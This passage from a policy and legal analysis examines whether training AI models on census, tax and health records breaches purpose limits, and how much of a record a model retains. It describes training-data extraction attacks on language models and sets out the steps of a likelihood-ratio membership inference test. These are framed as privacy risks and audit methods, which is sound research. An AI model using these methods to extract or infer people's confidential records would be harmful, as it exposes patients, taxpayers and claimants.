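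Under census law and CIPSEA, a purpose limit can be broken even when no record leaks, because both restrict use as well as disclosure. The agency therefore has to show that training serves a statistical purpose. It has a good argument, since training estimates probabilities from many records at once, and CIPSEA's definition of a statistical purpose covers the "estimation" of the characteristics of groups, along with methods that support such work. For example, if a statistical agency trains a model to sort people's descriptions of their jobs into standard occupation codes, the model helps to produce tables and seems well within the definition.

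The same mathematics could produce a model that drafts letters refusing benefits. Nobody would call that a statistical use, so the method of calculation cannot determine whether a use is statistical. The agency's intended use of the model is a better guide, but the agency may have no particular task in mind for a general-purpose assistant. It would then be difficult to show that the use was *exclusively* statistical, as CIPSEA requires.

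The question is harder still when the plan changes after training. CIPSEA defines a nonstatistical purpose as a use of data "in identifiable form", which suggests that the prohibition does not cover running a model free of identifiable data. But the duty to use the data exclusively for statistical purposes is in a separate provision that does not repeat the words about identifiable form. An agency's lawyer would rely on the definition, which would make identifiability decisive. A respondent's lawyer would argue from the duty that identifiability does not matter.

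The GDPR's allowance for statistics excludes decisions about a particular person, so it would not cover a model built to score individuals, even if a court accepted that weights are aggregate data. NHS England says that Foresight is meant to help "clinicians, planners and policymakers". Planners could use it for a statistical purpose, such as estimating how many beds a region will need, but a clinician who used it to decide how to treat one patient would fall outside the allowance. A developer would probably rely instead on the allowance for scientific research, whose definition has no equivalent ban on individual decisions.

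### Records without names in the Supreme Court

Foresight's defenders stressed that the records were de-identified. In the United States, two Supreme Court decisions make it hard to argue that removing names also removes the legal limits, at least for census and tax records.

In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), Essex County, New Jersey, and the city of Denver sought the Census Bureau's address lists to challenge their 1980 census counts. They suspected that the Bureau had missed residents by classing occupied homes as vacant. They argued that the law protected only the identity of respondents, so the Bureau could hand over lists that named nobody. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the law also protects the raw data people report, and that the address lists were part of that data.

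*Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987) concerned the clause in tax law that excludes from protection any data "in a form which cannot be associated with" a particular taxpayer. The church had asked for the tax authority's files on it, and argued that the clause covered whatever remained once officials deleted the identifying details. The Court held that deleting those details was not enough, because Congress had added the clause to let the tax authority keep publishing statistical studies, rather than to allow the release of redacted files.

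Both decisions count against an agency that strips the names from census forms or tax returns and then treats them as unrestricted training material. They are less helpful against the finished model, because neither rules out statistical compilations, and a model that has combined millions of returns and can reproduce none of them is more like a compilation than a redacted file. A model that has memorised particular returns would be closer to a redacted file, at least for those returns.

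The church and the local governments were outsiders asking for documents, so neither case concerned an agency's internal use of records. Quoting *Baldrige* to show that a purpose limit binds the Census Bureau's own use of a model would extend the decision well past its facts, although the Court's insistence that the information itself is protected would be a reasonable starting point.

### The European Health Data Space

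The European Union has written rules that address training and later use together. The European Health Data Space Regulation, which came into force in March 2025, sets up national bodies that can permit researchers, companies and public authorities to reuse health records. As adopted, the rules on reuse apply from March 2029 for most kinds of data. Article 53 lists the purposes for which a body may grant a permit. One is scientific research related to health or care, which includes training, testing and evaluating algorithms, among them AI systems. People can opt out of having their records reused.

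Article 54 then lists uses that are prohibited regardless of the permit's terms. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm a person or group and have legal, economic or similarly serious effects. The Article separately bans using the data to set insurance premiums, refuse credit or make worse job offers. It also bans using the data for advertising or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons.

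Under these rules, the developers of a European version of Foresight could apply for permission to train it for health research. They would not have to argue that heart attacks in 2023 were a consequence of the pandemic. They could not train it to set insurance premiums.

It is much less clear whether Article 54 covers someone who obtains the model later. The Article forbids certain uses of health data obtained under a permit. An insurer that bought an anonymous model from the permit holder would have obtained no such data, and could argue that it was running software on its own customers' information. The Article's ban on harmful decisions also refers to decisions about people "based on their electronic health data", which fits a patient in the training set better than a customer who was never in it. Article 54 might therefore still not cover the insurer in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example,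 which receives a voice-analysis model from a hospital. A court could read the Article more broadly to prevent such an obvious evasion, but the wording does not require that.

### Putting a trained model to a new use

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019), two computer scientists at Cornell, tested how easily someone can turn a model to a purpose its developers did not intend. Using seven datasets, they trained small neural networks for simple tasks, such as telling whether a photograph showed a man or a woman, and looked for information the networks had learned that they had not been trained to learn.

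In their first test, Song and Shmatikov used a network's representations, the lists of numbers it calculates from inputs on the way to its answers. They took the representations of new inputs from the last layer before the answer and trained a second network to predict a sensitive attribute from them. In the second test, they kept some of what the original network had learned, attached a new output stage and trained the result for the new task on a dataset between 2% and 10% of the size of the original. They compared this repurposed network with one trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

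| Original task | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy from representation (guessing) | Change from repurposing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from photographs of 500 people | Which person it is | 33.7% (1.4%) | +7.0 to +15.1 |
| Author's age, from tweets | Which author it is | 38.5% (6.9%) | +7.3 to +13.0 |
| Gender, from another set of faces | Race | 62.2% (42.5%) | +0.3 to +4.7 |
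| Mortality risk, from health records | Age band | 32.5% (16.0%) | −1.2 to +0.4 |

The networks had learned a good deal beyond their tasks. Training the gender network on faces of a single race barely reduced how accurately its representations revealed the race of new faces. Attempts to remove the unwanted information made the networks less accurate at their original tasks. With the tweets, one method cut that accuracy from 76% to 58% and still left the author identifiable 34% of the time.

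In Song and Shmatikov's tests on health records, the repurposed network did worse than one trained from scratch at three of the five dataset sizes and only marginally better at the other two, although they write that repurposed models always do better. The health data, a table of 112 yes-or-no facts about each patient, looks more like a typical government database than a photograph does. The large gains came from images and free text. On this evidence, an agency's case notes would be more useful to someone with a new purpose than its spreadsheets, though the tests used small networks and a single health dataset.

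Their technique is also dated, since current models need much less adaptation. Ellershaw explains that Foresight can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary of about 40,000 codes, at any future point. Someone who wanted to know which patients were likely to develop an alcohol problem would look up a different code, without having to attach a new output stage or collect a new dataset. With an ordinary language model, the user types a different instruction.

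Song and Shmatikov conclude that because nobody can list everything a model has learned, learning cannot itself be a regulated purpose, and regulators should focus on how people apply models. The advice to focus on applications is persuasive, but the claim that learning cannot be a regulated purpose goes too far. Even if an agency cannot say what a model has learned, it can say why it trained the model, and purpose limitation has always been about such reasons.

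A record can also affect its subject without anyone seeing it. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* reports experiments on four large datasets of heart tracings, chest X-rays and health records. Including a patient's earlier data in the training set could significantly change what the model later predicted for that patient. If an agency runs a model on people whose files helped to train it, some of them may get a different score because of those files, even though the score reveals nothing in them. These results are the best evidence that running a model can count as using a record, but they apply only to people whose records were in the training data.

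### From a revenue forecast to an audit list

Suppose the United States Treasury trains a model on tax returns to forecast revenue. From the other entries on a return, such as the type of business, its location and its sales, the model predicts the tax due. Call the entries for taxpayer *i* *x*ᵢ, and the model's prediction *f*(*x*ᵢ). To forecast next year's revenue, the Treasury adjusts the entries for expected growth and adds up the predictions:

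*R* = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)

No individual prediction matters, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. This is a statistical purpose on almost any definition.

Now the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, gets a copy. It runs the model on this year's returns and compares each prediction with *y*ᵢ, the tax that the person actually reported:

*g*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ

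A café owner with sales of $400,000 reports tax of $9,000, and the model predicts $21,000. The $12,000 gap puts the café near the top of the list for audit. Subtracting reported tax from predicted tax and sorting by the difference turns a forecast into an enforcement tool, without changing the model's weights or revealing any part of anyone's return.

American tax law probably allows this. Section 6103(j)(3) of the tax code lets Treasury staff inspect returns to prepare economic and financial forecasts if the head of their office requests it in writing with specific reasons. They may pass on what they learn only in a form that nobody can associate with a particular taxpayer. A model that leaks nothing seems to meet that condition. The IRS may examine the café's current return because choosing audits is part of tax administration. Every step has a legal basis, even though the Treasury obtained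 the training data for forecasting and the result is an audit.

The answer could depend on when Treasury officials decided to give the model to the IRS. If they already planned to do so when they asked for the returns, forecasting was not their only purpose, and the written request would be evidence of what they had told the officials who control access to the returns. If the idea came up two years later, the request was accurate and the training was lawful.

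The source of the data matters more. Suppose the Census Bureau had trained the same model on firms' confidential answers to an economic survey. Handing the model over for audits would serve the kind of purpose that section 9 of the census law exists to exclude. Whether it would breach section 9 depends on whether running the weights counts as using "the information furnished" by the firms. The café owner would get the same audit letter whether they had answered the survey or had only opened last month.

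Even in the lawful version, the training data could affect who gets a letter. If the café had under-reported for years and its returns were in the training set, the model might have learned to predict low figures for it. An honest competitor that opened recently would then look more suspicious by comparison. The experiments on medical models do not show that this would happen with tax returns, but they are a reason to check.

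### Whether the law can restrict what someone has learned

One reply is that the law has only ever restricted records, not the general knowledge people gain from them. A tax inspector who has read ten thousand returns knows what a café usually earns and can use that knowledge in the next job. Anyone may use a published census table to decide where to open a shop or where to look for tax evasion. For decades, the IRS has ranked returns for audit with formulas derived from the results of earlier audits, and nobody treats each new ranking as a new use of the earlier taxpayers' files. If every lesson drawn from restricted records carried the original limits, officials would be unable to use most of what they know about the economy for other purposes.

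This argument is strong against a blanket rule but weaker as history, because legislators have sometimes restricted derived information, as in section 8(c) of the census law. The comparison with the inspector is also imperfect, because an inspector's experience cannot be copied onto another department's computers overnight and applied to every taxpayer in the country. Survey respondents are also told that their answers will be used only to produce statistics, and the inspector read the returns under no such promise.

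A reasonable line would separate findings from tools. The Census Bureau is doing its job when it publishes the average profit margin of cafés, which tax officials can read like anyone else. But if it gives them a model that scores individual cafés, it has used confidential answers to build a tool for tax enforcement, or has at least allowed that to happen. The line would sometimes be hard to draw, since sufficiently detailed published tables could also be used to score a café. But courts deal with harder distinctions, and an agency would usually know whether it was releasing a finding or a tool.

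A US court could decide whether using information includes using a model trained on it, but it would need a case in which an agency lawfully trained a model on records covered by a limit on use, such as section 9 or CIPSEA, and then used the model for enforcement, without the model revealing any record. Someone would also have to bring that case, and the person most likely to object, the café owner facing an audit, may have no record in the training data and so no obvious right under the statute. In Europe, the Court of Justice could decide whether an organisation that relied on the allowance for research or statistics breaches purpose limitation when it later uses the resulting anonymous model to make decisions about individuals.

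Legislation would be quicker. A statute could treat running a model trained on restricted records as using those records, unless the model outputs only statistics that the agency could lawfully publish. It would also have to specify whether people whose records were not in the training data can complain. Where a government collects records under directions, as NHS England does with GP data, ministers could put the rule in the directions. The agreement covering Foresight already contained a version of this rule.

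## How much of a record stays in the weights

Under current law, the legal outcome often depends on what a model's weights contain. The contents would be irrelevant under a statute that treated running a trained model as using the records behind it. The EDPB's test for whether a model is anonymous depends on whether someone could extract a person's data from it, and an American agency that lends a model to another department is in a much weaker position if the weights hold identifiable files. Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training data, beyond the general patterns in it. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the same file can count as memorised by one measure but not by another.

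### Definitions of memorisation

In the standard test for memorisation, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. Success is good evidence that the model memorised the passage, but failure is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a different prompt or an examination of the weights might still recover the text.

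In its usual form this test makes the model choose the likeliest token at every step, so it gives the same answer each time. Most chatbots choose partly at random. Hayes and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), therefore ask how likely the model is to produce the passage. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate tokens, each calculated from the text before it:

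*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Even if every token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has only about 0.5%.

Suppose a clerk types the opening words of Dana Ortiz's case note and the model completes it correctly with probability 0.001. The chance that *n* independent queries all fail is (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. For a thousand queries that is about 0.37, so the chance that the real note appears at least once is about 63%. With three thousand queries, it rises to 95%. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the same formula for the number of queries an attacker needs.

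The clerk would still have to recognise the real note among hundreds of invented ones. Hayes and colleagues similarly describe the outputs as a crowd that can hide the true text. But a probability of 0.001 can also make a long passage look safer than it is. If fifty tokens have a joint probability of 0.1%, their individual probabilities average about 87%. If each is also the model's most likely token, anyone who sets the model to always pick the most likely token gets the passage on the first attempt. A single earnings figure with a probability of 0.001 is much harder to find, since hundreds of other figures may be more likely.

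Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that producing a string does not prove memorisation, because a model can complete a sum it has never seen. They define memorisation as excess information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and recording something to which a model gives probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits. Their measure for a training item *x* is

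mem(*x*) = *H*(*x* | reference) − *H*(*x* | reference and trained model)

where *H* is the number of bits needed to write down *x* with the help of the models named. The reference model stands for general knowledge of the subject.

Suppose a reference model familiar with benefit claims gives Ortiz's earnings of $1,840 a probability of 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the agency's model gives the same figure a probability of 1 in 2, or 1 bit. The agency's model then holds about 9 bits of information on Ortiz's earnings that did not come from general knowledge of claimants. This definition is the closest to the legal question because it separates facts about a person from facts about a group. It is also the hardest to apply, since a poor reference model makes ordinary knowledge look like memorisation.

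### Why models memorise

Training reduces the error in predicting the next token, and for most text the most efficient way to do that is to learn general patterns. But no general pattern predicts that one person earned exactly $1,840. Once the model has learned what people with back injuries tend to earn, it can predict this person's earnings better only by adjusting its weights to fit the exact figure. Each pass over the file repeats that adjustment, while training on other files shifts the weights in other directions.

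*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists four factors that experiments have found to increase memorisation or make memorised text easier to extract: rare or unique text, repeated text, larger models and longer prompts. Text can be both rare and repeated, such as an account number that appears in forty letters about one claimant. A model cannot work out that number from general patterns, and the repetition gives training more chances to store it.

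In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on repetition by controlling how often passages appeared in the training text. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, and added selected passages between one and 256 times each. These additions made up less than 0.1% of the text and included judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and invented biographies, each with nine details such as a birthday and an email address.

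In the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller collection, 16 copies of a biography were enough to let an attacker who knew most of it recover a missing detail almost every time. An attacker who knew only the name succeeded much less often. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in the smaller model and in models trained on more text. By the end of training, the model had lost biographies that appeared only in the first quarter, but it retained those from the last quarter better than those spread throughout.

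When an agency fine-tunes a model on case files, the files come at the end of training and make up most or all of the text at that stage. This suggests that fine-tuning is a bad way to use records that a model should forget, though this is an inference, because Wei and colleagues varied timing only within pretraining.

### Extraction from GPT-2 to commercial chatbots

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues began this line of work in 2019 by planting random strings in training data and checking whether the model gave them a higher probability than similar strings that weren't in the data. In 2021 they extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2 only by querying it, and in 2023 they found that larger models memorise more, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. Milad Nasr, Carlini and others then extracted training text from ChatGPT, a commercial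 product with safeguards. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that a filter that blocks every exact copy can still let slightly altered copies through, which is a problem for regulators such as HmbBfDI that recommend filters.

Those studies mostly reported averages, but *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual works. It moved a 100-token window through 200 books, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that each of 14 models would complete each passage. It counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

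The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised roughly 0.6% of passages sampled at random from a collection that included George Orwell's *1984*, but it had memorised effectively all of *1984* itself. Passages that it would complete at least half the time covered 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel from the same collection. Chance cannot explain these results, because in a novel published after the model's training ended, its probability of completing any given passage was below a ten-trillionth of one percent, apart from boilerplate and popular quotations.

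Safeguards reduce the extraction of training text from commercial systems but do not eliminate it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in 2025. They recovered nearly all of two copyrighted books from one system, though most of their attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

### Capacity and retention

Morris and colleagues also measured how much a model can store. They trained small models, with up to 20 million weights, on random sequences of tokens. Random text has no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by storing it. The amount stored stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight, even when they supplied more text.

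At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 25 billion bits. Divided among the roughly 330 million people in the United States, that is

7,000,000,000 × 3.6 ÷ 330,000,000 ≈ 76 bits each

Identifying one person among 330 million takes about 28 bits, because each bit halves the number of candidates and log₂(330,000,000) is about 28.3. The other 48 bits could hold a date of birth, which takes about 15, and an annual income to the nearest dollar, which takes about 20.

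The number of bits each weight stores is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 4, but an experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8. At 0.8, the model would have only 17 bits per person, too few to distinguish each person from everyone else.

The method of fine-tuning can matter more than this. Many organisations leave a model's original weights alone and train a small additional set, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits per adapter weight for one model. If Ortiz's agency trained an adapter with 20 million weights on its two million case files, the adapter could store 20 bits per file at that rate. If the agency retrained all 7 billion weights, the limit would be 12,600 bits per file, or about 1.6 kilobytes.

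These figures describe what a model could hold if it only stored records and divided its capacity equally among them. Real models use much of their capacity for grammar, facts and common patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity filled, then stored less about each one and became better at predicting new text. Models also divide the remaining capacity very unequally among memorised passages, as *1984* shows.

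Foresight, the NHS model, has 243 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 15 bits for each of its 57 million patients, and it takes nearly 26 bits to identify one patient among them. Foresight therefore cannot have memorised most patients' histories. But it has more than enough capacity to have memorised a few thousand in full, and only a test could show whether it did.

### Health records and personal details

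Hospital records resemble restricted government files more closely than any other records researchers have tested in any depth. Like a benefit file, a hospital record mixes standard wording with facts about one person.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's health system with the identifying details left in. One model's 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 identifiers that also appeared in the matching patient's notes: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The total is alarming but hard to interpret, because a model can guess some ages without having memorised anything, and the example given for names is a doctor's signature.

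Li and colleagues at Yale read 200 outputs that overlapped with the source notes and found 98 sensitive items that do not count as standard identifiers, including histories of drug use and family relationships. Removing names from the notes would not have removed these items. The researchers also tracked one model through ten passes over the records and found that memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. An agency that stopped training when its model was most accurate would therefore have a model that had already memorised some of its files.

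In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to fine-tune models to write follow-up plans. Names appeared in the text the models read but not in the plans they had to write. The researchers then gave the models the words that came before a name and checked whether they produced the name. The smallest Llama model they tested got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. When the researchers also supplied the name's first letter, its correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but those 91 included only 15 different names.

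They also counted any output that matched a name anywhere in the summaries, whoever it belonged to. By that count, the fine-tuned model produced 11,754 names, but the same model had produced 9,638 before it was trained on any of the records. Many names are common, so a model that writes plausible German surnames will often match a real patient's name without having seen the records.

How often a name appeared in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. The link is weaker than Wei and colleagues found, perhaps because they repeated whole passages, while the Munich names recurred in different settings and were of no use for the task. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than how often it appears.

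Other health models learn from sequences of codes, as Foresight does. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) devised six tests for such models and applied them to one trained on MIMIC-IV, a public research collection of hospital records. In the test for sensitive diagnoses, they took part of a patient's history, removed any code that revealed the condition, and had the model generate many continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of these included the diagnosis.

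When given only a patient's age, the model flagged no one. When given the first 50 codes of each history, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition. It was correct for 72% of them but found only 11% of the patients who had such a condition. Some of the model's predictions are ordinary medical inferences. For example, it predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might. Its prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little besides a history of falls is harder to explain without memorisation.

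To test whether the model had memorized a patient's record or learned a general pattern, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction changed. This is a weak test, because drinking problems vary with age, and a model that had learned only that pattern would also change its prediction. They also examined patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that occurred only once in the training data. Two prompts revealed a sensitive condition, but in both cases the rare code strongly implied it.

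Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, developed a better way to separate memorisation from medical knowledge. They trained a model on the histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each history. Nothing in medicine predicts the label, so a model that recovers it better than chance must have memorised something about the patients. They scored recovery on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

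The model reached 0.549 for patients in its training data and stayed at 0.5 for everyone else. To check that the test could detect memorisation, Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overtrained another model on 1,000 patients, and it recovered their labels almost perfectly. The main model memorised little, although it had room to store a label for every patient. It had 49.5 million weights, so at an estimated 3.6 bits per weight, those labels would have taken up about 0.1% of its capacity.

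| Study | What the model had to produce | After training on the records | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szep and colleagues | Names in discharge summaries, first letter supplied | 91 correct (15 different names) | 25 correct (15 different names) before fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | An exact run of 30 tokens, from a 50-token prompt | 2.29% | 0.00% before fine-tuning |
| Li and colleagues | An exact run of 30 tokens, from a 500-token prompt | 28.17% | 7.24% before fine-tuning |
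| Stibbe and colleagues | A depression diagnosis | 16.4% of continuations | 16.8% for patients outside the training data |
| Stibbe and colleagues | A random label | 0.549 | 0.500 for patients outside the training data |

The Yale figures for a 500-token prompt include standard phrases that occur in many patients' notes, which is why even the original model scored 7%. The MIMIC-IV result on depression is reassuring but limited, because the prompts were short and the generated text may have ended before the point in the record where the diagnosis appears.

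### Tables and case files

How much a model memorises of a famous book is a poor guide to how much it will memorise of a tax return. *Harry Potter* appears on the web in many copies and quotations, while a person's return for 2024 should appear in the training data only once. For that reason alone, a model should memorise far less of the return.

Official forms are more repetitive than they look. A claimant who renews a benefit every year submits nearly the same form each time, and the agency's letters quote it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that standard deduplication software misses near-copies. Ten annual renewals could therefore count almost as much as ten copies of one form, and fine-tuning for several passes would multiply the effect.

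Much of what a model memorises from forms will be the wording of the questions, which is the same for two million people and identifies none of them. A high rate of exact matches may therefore reveal little about anyone. The danger is in the values people enter. A nine-digit Social Security number takes about 30 bits to store and cannot be guessed from context. A diagnosis chosen from a short list takes only a few bits, but it is easy to predict, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model memorised it.

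Free text seems to carry more risk than tables. The Yale models reproduced long runs of patients' notes, whereas the models trained on medical codes retained only faint traces of individual patients. The comparison is not fair, because the Yale models had more than a hundred times as many weights as Stibbe and colleagues' model. These studies also do not show what would happen if an agency fine-tuned a large language model on tables written out as text.

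Wei and colleagues, and Tonekaboni and colleagues, both found that an attacker who has only a name or an age can learn much less from a model than one who has a long extract from the record. Strangers rarely have such an extract, but a former spouse, an employer or another government department may already know most of what is in a person's file and want only the rest.

### The reply that most records never come out

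*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, a 2025 paper that argues for paying more attention to other privacy risks, calls the danger of exact copying "overrated". *Position* (2025) notes that models usually see pretraining text only a few times among vast amounts of other text, and that text appearing fewer than four times has not posed a significant risk. An experiment by Morris and colleagues supports this. They carefully removed duplicates from their training text and found that, once the training set was large enough, their models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen.

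The reply is strong for pretraining on web text, and the Munich and MIMIC-IV results suggest that it also holds for many health records. It is weaker for fine-tuning on a modest number of files over several passes, which the Yale experiment did and an agency would probably do.

It also does not measure what confidentiality rules require. Section 9 of the census law protects any particular person or establishment, with no exception for a small proportion of respondents. The EDPB's test for models likewise covers every person in the training data. Under its July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation, a re-identification technique can count as successful even if it works against only one person, as *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* explains (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026).

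An extraction rate of 0.1% could mean that each of two million claimants has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure per query. It could also mean that 2,000 of them are exposed every time and the rest never. A lawyer could defend the first model under a rule based on what someone could *reasonably* infer, such as CIPSEA's, at least if nobody could tell which answers were true. The second model discloses 2,000 people's files, and it is no defence that the other 1,998,000 are safe. Memorisation of books looks much more like the second case.

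Even a rate of zero would settle only confidentiality, not whether the agency was allowed to train on the files.

### A test on real government files

None of these experiments used tax returns, census forms or benefit files. An agency could run a decisive experiment, because it has the records and can work inside a secure research environment.

The department would first set aside all the records of a random tenth of the people in the files, then train the model on the rest exactly as planned for real use. It would add a random value to every file, as Stibbe and colleagues did, so that part of the test would not require telling memory from good prediction. It would then measure the probability the model gives to each person's earnings, diagnosis and other sensitive values, once with only the name in the prompt, once with the details a relative or another department might know, and once with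 the whole file except the value in question. Software can read these probabilities directly from the model, without sending thousands of queries about each person.

The agency should do this for everyone, because a sample can easily miss rare failures. If it tested 10,000 of two million files and extracted none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (600 people) at the 95% confidence level. Brännvall and colleagues warn that a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand cannot reliably detect a leak that affects only a few in a thousand. They want anyone who relies on such a test to validate it first on cases where the answer is known, and to report the smallest leak it could have found. An overtrained model like the one in the MIMIC-IV study would be one such case.

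The highest probabilities matter more than the average. If the model assigns a probability above one half to the exact earnings of a few hundred people in the training data, and nothing close to that for anyone in the reserved tenth, then the weights hold those people's records in any sense likely to matter to a court, however low the average is. If the two groups match even at the highest probabilities, and the random values stay at chance, the agency has good evidence that this model retained nobody's file in a form these prompts could reveal. The agency would need to repeat the test for case notes and for tables, with adapters and with full retraining, and after different numbers of passes, since the experiments on health records suggest that each of these could change the result.

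## Whether anyone can prove that a record was used in training

An agency that ran this experiment would know whose files it had trained on, but a claimant, regulator or judge would usually have to find out from the model or the agency's paperwork. Membership inference means judging from a model whether a given record was in its training data.

Membership inference, an attack that tests whether a record was used in training, threatens people when their presence in the file is itself secret. If an agency trained a model only on a register of cancer patients, anyone who could tell that Dana Ortiz's record was in the training data would learn that Ortiz has had cancer, even if the model never reproduced any of the record. For this reason, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tested their early version of the attack on hospital discharge records in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning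 Models* (2016). DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), written for British secure research environments, includes a case study on discovering whether a famous person has had cancer.

The same technique could help an enforcer, who has to show that a model was trained on restricted records even if the model leaks nothing. But an enforcer needs much stronger evidence than a snooper does. An insurer or a former spouse can act on a suspicion, so a test too weak for a court can still harm Ortiz.

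### How the test works

Training reduces a model's error, or loss, on the text it processes, so a low loss on a record suggests that the record was in the training data. But a form full of standard answers has a low loss in any competent model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, correct for this by comparing the suspect model with others that the investigator trains:

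1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar records, some with Ortiz's file and some without it.
2. Measure each reference model's loss on the file. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with the file and another to the rest.
3. Measure the suspect model's loss on the file and calculate the likelihood ratio, Λ = *p*(loss | trained with the file) ÷ *p*(loss | trained without it).
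4. Conclude that the file was in the training data if Λ is above a threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose the loss on Ortiz's file averages 2.0 for models trained with the file and 2.2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups, and the suspect model's loss is 2.05. That loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the agency trained on the file as if it did not. But to keep false alarms to 1%, the investigator would have to require a ratio of about 14, so she could not conclude from this result whether the agency trained on the file. At that threshold, the test would catch about 37% of the files in the training data.

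That 37% is the true positive rate, and the 1% of other files that the test wrongly flags is the false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, because average accuracy doesn't show whether a test can identify anyone reliably. For example, a test that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. In a file of a million people, the first test exposes a thousand, while the second is practically useless.

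Carlini and colleagues found that a simple test based only on loss was right 60% of the time about whether an image had been used to train an image classifier. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to be training data, only 48% had been used in training.

### Results on pretrained models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports five tests of whether a passage was in a model's training data, run on models with up to 12 billion weights. Each test's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random training passage above a random passage from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5, and no test exceeded 0.6 except on computer code.

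A model that trains once on a vast collection of text keeps little trace of any one passage, and new text overlaps heavily with old text. Duan and colleagues found that about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in the training data. Earlier studies had seemed more successful at identifying training text because they compared it with text written later, so their tests were partly detecting when the text was written.

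Most earlier work on large models avoided training reference models because it takes a lot of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them, with up to 1 billion weights each, to evaluate the likelihood-ratio test properly. After a single pass over a dataset of typical size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, ten passes raised it from 0.573 to 0.797. For many passages, changing the random order of the training data could change whether the test classified them as training data.

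Of the 1,000 passages that the test ranked highest, 713 were in the training data. But even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model's weights can therefore contain evidence that it was trained on a record even when nobody could realistically extract the record.

The best-controlled experiment is more recent. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose at random which document in each pair to add to the training data. The institute's own run, which otherwise used the same data, showed how the model behaved without the added documents, which is a better comparison than a real investigator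 would have.

When a previously unseen document was inserted into the training data once, it gained more probability than its partner in 85% of pairs. But at a 1% false positive rate, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents, or 8.8% with a score that adjusted for how noisy each document was. For scientific papers, the share caught rose from 6% with one copy to 79% with eight, although the eight-copy figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

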